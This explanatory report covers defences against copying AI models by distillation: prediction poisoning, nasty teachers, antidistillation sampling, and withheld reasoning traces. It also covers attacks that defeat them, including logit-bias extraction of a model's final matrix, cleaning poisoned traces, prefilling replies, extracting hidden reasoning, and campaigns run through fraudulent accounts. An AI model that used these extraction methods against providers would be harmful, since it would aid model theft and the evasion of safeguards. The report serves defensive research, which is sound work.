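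The basic version may change the top class, so it lowers the target's accuracy somewhat. On MNIST, it reduced a copy's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8% while lowering the target's by less than 1 point. On photographs of 200 bird species, it reduced a copy's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9% while lowering the target's by 2 points. But returning only labels lowered the bird copy's accuracy by almost the same amount, 23.4 points, without reducing the target's accuracy.

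Orekondy and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the top class. It lowered copies' accuracy by at least 20% on every dataset, but copiers recovered most or all of the loss by using only the labels. The basic version lowered a copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9 points even when the copier used only labels, because some of the labels were wrong. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) presents a label-only copying method as a way around such defences. It reports that a stronger setting of prediction poisoning lowered its CIFAR-10 target's accuracy from 91.56% to 89.45%.

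Harming a label-only copier thus requires wrong labels, which honest users may also receive. Ullah and Khojasteh measured the effect on both the target and the copy by lifting ADS-C's limit for a random tenth of images at strength 3. The label-only copy lost 8.5 points of accuracy on each dataset, little more than the target lost. On CIFAR-100, the target lost 6.4 points and the copy fell from 47.0% to 38.5%. On CIFAR-10, the target lost 7.9 points and the copy fell from 81.6% to 73.1%.

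An owner could get a better trade-off between accuracy and protection by giving wrong labels only to copiers. A target can mislabel unrelated photographs and still be accurate on ordinary test images, so adaptive misinformation, another defence from 2019, answers unfamiliar queries wrongly. *RADEP* (Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each query a suspicion score and adds more noise as the score rises. The score increases when the target is uncertain, so an honest user with a difficult image may also receive a worse answer. A copier whose queries resemble ordinary ones, like the copier in the ADS-C experiments, is hard to identify.

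### Nasty teachers

ADS-C and prediction poisoning alter the answers of a finished model. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, instead trained the model itself to give misleading probabilities, and called the result a nasty teacher. They first trained an ordinary network, then trained a second one of the same architecture to minimise

$$\text{loss on true labels}\;-\;\omega\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{nasty}}(\tau)\,\|\,p^{\text{ordinary}}(\tau)\big)$$

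The first term keeps the nasty teacher accurate, and the second rewards it for differing from the ordinary network at temperature $\tau$. A larger weight $\omega$ makes it differ more from the ordinary network but also makes it less accurate. At a raised temperature, the nasty teacher's outputs had several peaks for unrelated classes, such as bird and dog, while the ordinary network's outputs had only one peak.

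The students learned mostly from the teacher's probabilities, with a 10% weight on the true labels:

| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-18 teacher | Nasty ResNet-18 teacher | Student | Student without a teacher | Student of ordinary teacher | Student of nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.13% | 94.56% | Small CNN | 86.64% | 87.75% | 82.46% |
| | | | ResNet-18 | 95.13% | 95.39% | 93.41% |
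| CIFAR-100 | 77.44% | 77.42% | ShuffleNetV2 | 71.17% | 74.24% | 64.49% |
| | | | MobileNetV2 | 69.12% | 73.11% | 3.45% |
| | | | ResNet-18 | 77.44% | 79.03% | 74.81% |

On CIFAR-100, the nasty teacher was only 0.02 points less accurate than the ordinary one, yet every student did worse with it than with no teacher. Other nasty teachers lost more accuracy, up to 2.60 points for a larger one on Tiny-ImageNet. Ma and colleagues suggest that small students lose the most accuracy because they rely more on their teachers. That doesn't explain why MobileNetV2 collapsed while ShuffleNetV2, another small network, lost only about 7 points compared with no teacher. MobileNetV2 may have collapsed because its training failed, not because it absorbed more false information.

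Every student in the table had true labels and would have done better without the teacher. A copier without true labels could use the nasty teacher's top classes, which were nearly as accurate as the ordinary teacher's, but the experiments didn't include such a student. In *Distilling the Undistillable*, Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) later developed two methods that increased learning from nasty teachers by up to 68.63%. The largest gain probably comes from a student whose accuracy the original defence had reduced almost to chance.

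*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It reports tuning Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B to produce both easier-to-distil and harder-to-distil versions of each. The harder-to-distil Gemma model matched or beat its original on all seven reported scores, and the harder-to-distil Qwen model stayed within a point of its original or improved on it.

### What honest users lose

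ADS-C doesn't harm users who read only the top class, but many users also need the confidence. A clinic might accept a classifier's answer when its confidence exceeds 95% and send the other images to a doctor. In the dog example, the limit preserved the label but cut the confidence from 98% to 49%, so a rule like the clinic's would send a clear image for review. A user who weighs the probabilities by how harmful each mistake would be could make the wrong decision even though the label is right.

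The KL divergence between the original and altered answers in that example is 0.65. Ullah and Khojasteh report an average of 0.8 to 0.9 on CIFAR-100 at their recommended setting, so the typical change was larger. They acknowledge this drawback but argue that it affects almost entirely the copier, because an honest user of a classifier reads the label.

If that is true, the owner could stop returning probabilities. The copier would then have the same labels that ADS-C leaves intact, and no honest user would receive a misleading number. ADS-C is better only against a copier who trusts the probabilities, or where customers' software requires probabilities but makes little use of them. Milder changes would do less harm to users who need calibrated answers, but would also protect less. *D-ADD* (2025) makes the same criticism of any defence that alters every answer, whether or not the query looks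 malicious.

### Antidistillation sampling for language models

ADS-C adapts a defence for language models, which Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, introduced to protect written reasoning. Here the owner scores every possible next token by how much training on it would harm a proxy student. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the proxy's loss on a set of reasoning problems. One small training step on token $y$ changes that loss in proportion to the left side of

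$$\nabla\ell(\theta)\cdot\nabla\log p(y;\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{\log p(y;\theta+\varepsilon\nabla\ell(\theta))-\log p(y;\theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Calculating the left side directly would take a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary. The right side needs only the next-token probabilities of the proxy and of one slightly worsened version of it. The teacher then draws its next token from

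$$\hat p(y)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\Delta(y)\Big)$$

where $\Delta(y)$ is the score from the right side and $\tau$ is the sampling temperature. The copier sees only the chosen tokens, so there are no intact labels beneath altered probabilities for it to fall back on. But nothing guarantees that the teacher will still reach the right answer.

Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model as the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B as the student, with a proxy from a different model family. As $\lambda$ rose, both teacher and student got worse, the student more so. The teacher could still score 70% on a mathematics test when training on its traces left the student worse than before distillation. Raising the temperature alone did the same harm only when the teacher's score fell to 20%.

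A teacher model can score 70% even when its text is seriously damaged. In one published example with the teacher at 82% accuracy, the reasoning is readable apart from a stray number and an odd phrase. In another, at 70.8%, the teacher repeats the word "fiber", says that its role is to provide XML-RPC requests, and then solves the problem correctly. This output would satisfy a user who wanted only the answer, but not one who wanted to check the reasoning.

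### Testing a defence against a copier who adapts

Such visible damage also helps the copier decide what to discard. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, trained a student that gives each trace a weight according to how much learning from it should improve the student's results on other problems. Repetitive or garbled traces then count for little. The researchers compared this adaptive student with a passive one that weights all traces equally, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

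| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.00× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.93× |
| Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.64× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by about 5 points and the passive student's by 23, but it lowered the adaptive student's by only about 5. Product of experts, the defence that Allouah and colleagues propose, raises the token probabilities of the teacher and a weaker model to chosen powers and multiplies them. This makes the teacher avoid text that only a stronger model would be likely to write. It took less compute than antidistillation sampling and produced more readable traces, as scored by another language model.

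Allouah and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a defence jointly by how much an adaptive student learns, how much the defence slows generation, and how good the released traces are. Their adaptive student only reweights text it already has, so a copier who can also send new queries could learn more.

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) examined what such a copier could do. They argue that any claim about a defence should state how many queries the copier can send, how many different prompts it has, and what the API lets it see and control. On GSM8K, they tested only settings where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. Deleting repeated passages, which needs no extra queries, was alone enough to make the traces useful again at every setting. When the copier could also send twice as many queries as it had prompts,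 and retry the problems that the teacher got wrong, the student recovered almost fully at the three mildest settings. Retrying these problems requires a way to check answers, which a copier won't have for every task.

Some APIs let a customer write the beginning of the model's reply. Starting every reply with the word "First" raised the student's accuracy by about 5 more points. With enough queries, the student then recovered almost fully at every setting tested.

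Libon and colleagues suggest basing the copier's query budget on how many queries honest users need under the defence. If a weakened teacher needs two attempts on average to solve a problem, an honest user will send two queries per problem, and a fair test should allow the copier the same number. Under this rule, a stronger defence is tested against a copier with more queries. Tests that stop at distillation may still be too favourable to the defence, since Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that further training nearly erased the harm from low and mild settings of antidistillation sampling.

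## Reasoning models that return answers, summaries or full traces

Companies that sell access to reasoning models protect them mostly by withholding text rather than altering it. Customers get the final answer and often a summary of the reasoning, but not the full trace. Withholding the trace should make copies worse if the summary leaves out something a student model needs. Two experiments published in autumn 2026 seem to give conflicting results on whether it does.

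### What customers receive in late 2026

The APIs for GPT, Claude and Gemini models return the final answer unchanged but replace the trace with a summary, as Javaheri and colleagues describe. Of the three models they queried, Claude's summaries were the most concise and GPT-5 mini's the most verbose. Owners who publish a model's parameters can't withhold its trace, because anyone who runs the model can see every token.

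Suppose a customer asks for the width of a rectangle that has an area of 96 square centimetres and is 4 centimetres longer than it is wide:

| What the API returns | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer | 8 cm |
| Summary | Solves a quadratic equation for the width and rejects the negative solution. |
| Full trace | All the algebra, including a wrong factorisation, the check that exposes it and the correction |

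A student model trained only on answers has to find its own method. A summary gives it a plan, and a full trace also shows how to carry out the plan and catch mistakes. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* similarly argues for withholding traces because they can reveal information missing from the final answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls traces a prime target for copiers. Providers also worry that a copy will gain dangerous abilities, such as exploiting software flaws, without the original's safeguards. According to Javaheri and colleagues, summaries also reduce the risk that a model will reveal passwords it has memorised.

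Hiding reasoning traces also hurts honest customers, since a summary may leave out early signs that an automated process is going wrong. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for the hidden tokens and need them to notice such problems.

### What token probabilities gave away

Log-probabilities can reveal part of a language model's parameters. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers $h$ by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

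$$z=Wh$$

The result $z$ contains a logit for every token. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and $h$ has 1,024 entries, each answer contains 50,000 logits, but they can vary in only 1,024 independent directions. A copier who collects the logits for 2,000 different prompts can count these directions and so learn the number of entries in $h$, called the hidden size. The directions also determine $W$, up to a change of coordinates that leaves the model's outputs the same.

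The APIs returned log-probabilities for only a few tokens per query, but some let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens, which made it possible to obtain log-probabilities for the rest of the vocabulary a few tokens at a time. For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final matrix of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found that their hidden sizes were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000.

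OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. As one defence, the paper suggests refusing requests that both raise token scores and ask for log-probabilities. Hiding the log-probabilities alone isn't enough, because the paper also describes slower attacks that use only the tokens the model chooses.

The final matrix is a small part of a large model, and a copier who has only that matrix can't reproduce the model's answers. Reasoning traces don't reveal parameters directly, but a student model trained on them can learn to solve problems, which is usually what a copier wants.

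### Two comparisons in which full traces did better

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a test of how much full traces help in training a student model. The teacher, a model in the same class as GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship from September, worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. Two students started from the same model. One trained on the summaries that customers see, and the other on the full traces. Both then had a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

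The Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) gives the students' scores on two cybersecurity tests. ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browser components. These scores are for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens:

| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full traces | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% | 6.4 |
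| | After | 26.2% | 36.0% | 9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% | 11.8 |
| | After | 30.6% | 38.4% | 7.8 |

The student trained on full traces did better on both tests, before and after reinforcement learning. But with a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, with 18.0% against 13.6% for the student trained on full traces. Full traces therefore seem to help most when the student can reason at length.

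OpenAI concludes that protecting traces limits how much ability a copier can take. The scores support this, but measuring how much protection summaries provide would also require the score of a student trained with the same reinforcement learning and no distillation. If that student scored 25% on ExploitBench, returning only summaries would have removed nearly all the benefit of copying, whereas a score of 5% would mean that most of the benefit remained.

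Anthropic found a similar advantage for full traces in ordinary programming. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* reports that a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. The difference of 43 problems is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of problems, but it could still depend on the details of training.

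### Rebuilt traces that worked as well as full ones

Javaheri and colleagues had reached a different result in September 2026. They argue that a serious copier would follow distillation with reinforcement learning, so researchers should also judge a defence by how good the copy is after that second step.

They first compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics questions. Most students learned from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. In almost every case, reinforcement learning alone produced a more accurate student than distillation alone. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best results, but they could test this combination only on students with up to 3 billion parameters.

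Distillation helped in a way that ordinary accuracy partly hides. It increased the number of problems that a student could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made those successes more frequent. If a student has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A student that has a 5% chance of solving a problem per attempt has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Doubling its accuracy to 10% raises that chance to 99.9%, so in either case reinforcement learning will almost certainly have a correct solution to reward. A student with a 0.01% chance per attempt has only a 0.6% chance of succeeding in 64 attempts, so it has almost nothing to learn from. This suggests that rough training data can be good enough, as long as it enables the student to solve hard problems occasionally.

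The main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B as the student and the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher. It compared the teacher's full traces with traces rebuilt from its answers and from summaries of its reasoning. The rebuilt traces only had to be useful for training, not match the originals. On two sets of harder mathematics problems, MATH500 and Minerva, students trained on the rebuilt traces scored lower than those trained on the full traces immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, there was essentially no gap. Both groups also did better than a student that had reinforcement learning without distillation, so the gap didn't close merely because distillation had stopped helping.

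The result was similar for commercial teachers:

| Teacher | Student's training data | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, after reinforcement learning | Full and rebuilt traces | Essentially no gap |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full and rebuilt traces | Similar performance |
| GPT-5 mini | Full and rebuilt traces | Similar performance |
| Gemini Flash 3.6 | Rebuilt traces only | No comparison with full traces |

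These comparisons leave out GSM8K, the set of easier school problems. Javaheri and colleagues explain that copiers are more likely to want help with problems their own models can't solve. But they report that students trained on rebuilt traces sometimes lost more of their earlier ability on GSM8K than students trained on full traces.

### Reinforcement learning after poisoned traces

In the same paper, Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths. Savani and colleagues designed this method to make a teacher's traces harmful to students trained on them. The teacher was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student had 0.5 billion parameters. The three strengths lowered the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original level. A teacher that normally solves 60% of problems would then solve 54%, 42% or about 8%.

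| Teacher's loss of performance | Student after distillation | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Worse than the student of unaltered traces | Almost the same |
| 30% | Worse than the student of unaltered traces | Almost the same |
| 86% | Worse than the student of unaltered traces | Still worse |

At the two lower strengths, the student was more accurate than it would have been with reinforcement learning alone, so the copier still benefited from the altered traces. The strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, but at that setting the teacher failed at most of its task. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a company to accept in a product. The experiment tested one small student, and only on mathematics, so it doesn't rule out better results with other students or subjects.

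### Why the experiments might disagree

OpenAI's student trained on summaries as customers receive them, whereas the students in Javaheri and colleagues' mathematics experiments trained on full-length solutions rebuilt from summaries. A student trained directly on summaries may learn to write summaries, and so skip working that it needs to reach the right answer. The scores at different token budgets fit this explanation, because OpenAI's summary-trained student did better when it had to be brief and worse when it could reason for longer. A copier who rebuilt the traces might therefore lose less than OpenAI's figures suggest. But rebuilding alone didn't remove the whole difference, since students trained on rebuilt traces also scored lower until they had reinforcement learning.

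How useful summaries are for copying a model could also depend on the subject. In mathematics, a summary and a final answer often leave only routine algebra to fill in. A model looking for a software flaw may test many ideas, and its reasons for abandoning one may appear only in the trace. Javaheri and colleagues tested only mathematics, but they expect their result to extend to coding agents because these agents reveal many intermediate outputs along with their summaries. Anthropic's result on SWE-bench Verified is some evidence against that expectation. However, Anthropic's comparison apparently used unaltered summaries, and Javaheri and colleagues list the company among those whose evaluations stopped after distillation.

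OpenAI's tests also required more transfer between kinds of task. Its student models were trained on programming and defensive work and then had to exploit flaws, while those of Javaheri and colleagues were trained and tested on mathematics. Full traces may contain general methods, such as checking an assumption before building on it, that help more on unfamiliar tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cybersecurity abilities even when the training exchanges contain little about those subjects.

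More reinforcement learning might have closed the gap OpenAI found between the students trained on full traces and on summaries, since the company used only a small amount. The scores before and after it are inconclusive, because the gap shrank by 4 points on SEC-bench Pro but grew by 3.4 points on ExploitBench. The ratio of the full-trace student's score to the summary-trained student's fell on both tests, from 1.46 to 1.37 on ExploitBench and from 8.9 to 1.3 on SEC-bench Pro. The second drop is so large partly because the summary-trained student had started at only 1.5%.

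Student size is the strongest reason to doubt that the mathematics result will hold for large copies. The largest student that Javaheri and colleagues trained with both methods had 3 billion parameters. In earlier experiments by Li and colleagues, students up to that size learned more from short traces, while larger students learned more from long ones. A small student may be unable to use what a full trace adds to a rebuilt one. 日本時事新聞 doesn't give the size of OpenAI's students, so this explanation is a guess. The teachers also differed, and Javaheri and colleagues deliberately avoided the providers' most capable models.

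The two results are compatible if unaltered summaries are worse training data than full traces but contain enough information for a copier to make up much of the difference. To test this, researchers could train small and large students on summaries, rebuilt traces and full traces from the same mathematics and security problems, then measure the gaps after increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI plans to repeat its experiment with other students and training procedures.

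### Copying on an industrial scale

Real copiers have collected far more data than these experiments used. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges it had found to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Its September report describes larger campaigns:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
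| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Together these come to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign generated almost 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

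The copiers used some exchanges for tasks other than producing examples for a student to imitate. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean text it had already collected, and that Xiaomi used Claude to judge the quality of answers. In the earlier campaign, DeepSeek had Claude grade responses for reinforcement learning. A grade contains much less text than a trace, but the copier can use it to decide which of its own model's answers to reward, even when the trace is hidden.

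In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The report accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and describes distillation as the core of their AI development. It also says the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

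The advisory lists the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after that period, in August and September 2025. Neither can have contributed to the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The agencies may have had later versions in mind, but the text doesn't make this clear.

The agencies recommend that US companies subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers. Most honest customers would then get unaltered responses, but the results on antidistillation sampling show that the altered text could still be useful to a copier.

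China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September, saying they had no factual or legal basis and calling distillation a widely used and neutral technique (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation in 2025, while *Nature* was reviewing its paper on R1. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI model revealed in landmark paper* (Gibney, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's researchers denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, which could have included AI-generated text. Their reply doesn't address the 2026 campaigns against Claude.

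Most of the public evidence about who was responsible comes from the companies that say they were copied. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of another campaign in the summer of 2026, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence. Even if all the attributions are right, counts of exchanges don't show how much the copying improved the resulting models.

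### Less data doesn't necessarily mean worse copies

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new safeguards have reduced the data copiers collect by about 90 to 99%. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, specifies that the company counted reasoning tokens, which had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100. The estimate does not measure the quality of the copies.

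The quality of copies may fall much less than the number of exchanges. If the same reduction applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 and 15 million would remain, and the upper figure is close to the total for all three companies in February. Anthropic also says its own research achieved significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. A copier that loses most of its data can rebuild traces from summaries, choose its remaining queries more carefully or do more reinforcement learning. Measuring the effect on quality would require training student models on the amounts of data available before and after the change.

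OpenAI's figures show large improvements in keeping full traces secret, but they don't measure what a copier can learn from the summaries that OpenAI still provides, either. 日本時事新聞 reports that automated attackers obtained the reasoning behind earlier answers in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. For the reasoning behind the current answer, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

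The safeguards have drawbacks for other customers. GPT-6.2 discards its earlier reasoning if a developer's software edits the preceding conversation, which can make later answers slower, more expensive and sometimes worse. 许 reports that Anthropic's filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests and that customers pay for blocked requests. 许 also reports that the company has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from copiers.

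A copier can also move to a less protected target. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up after safeguards made the results worse. Zhipu then switched to another US company's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's responses. Its employees chose these two models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.
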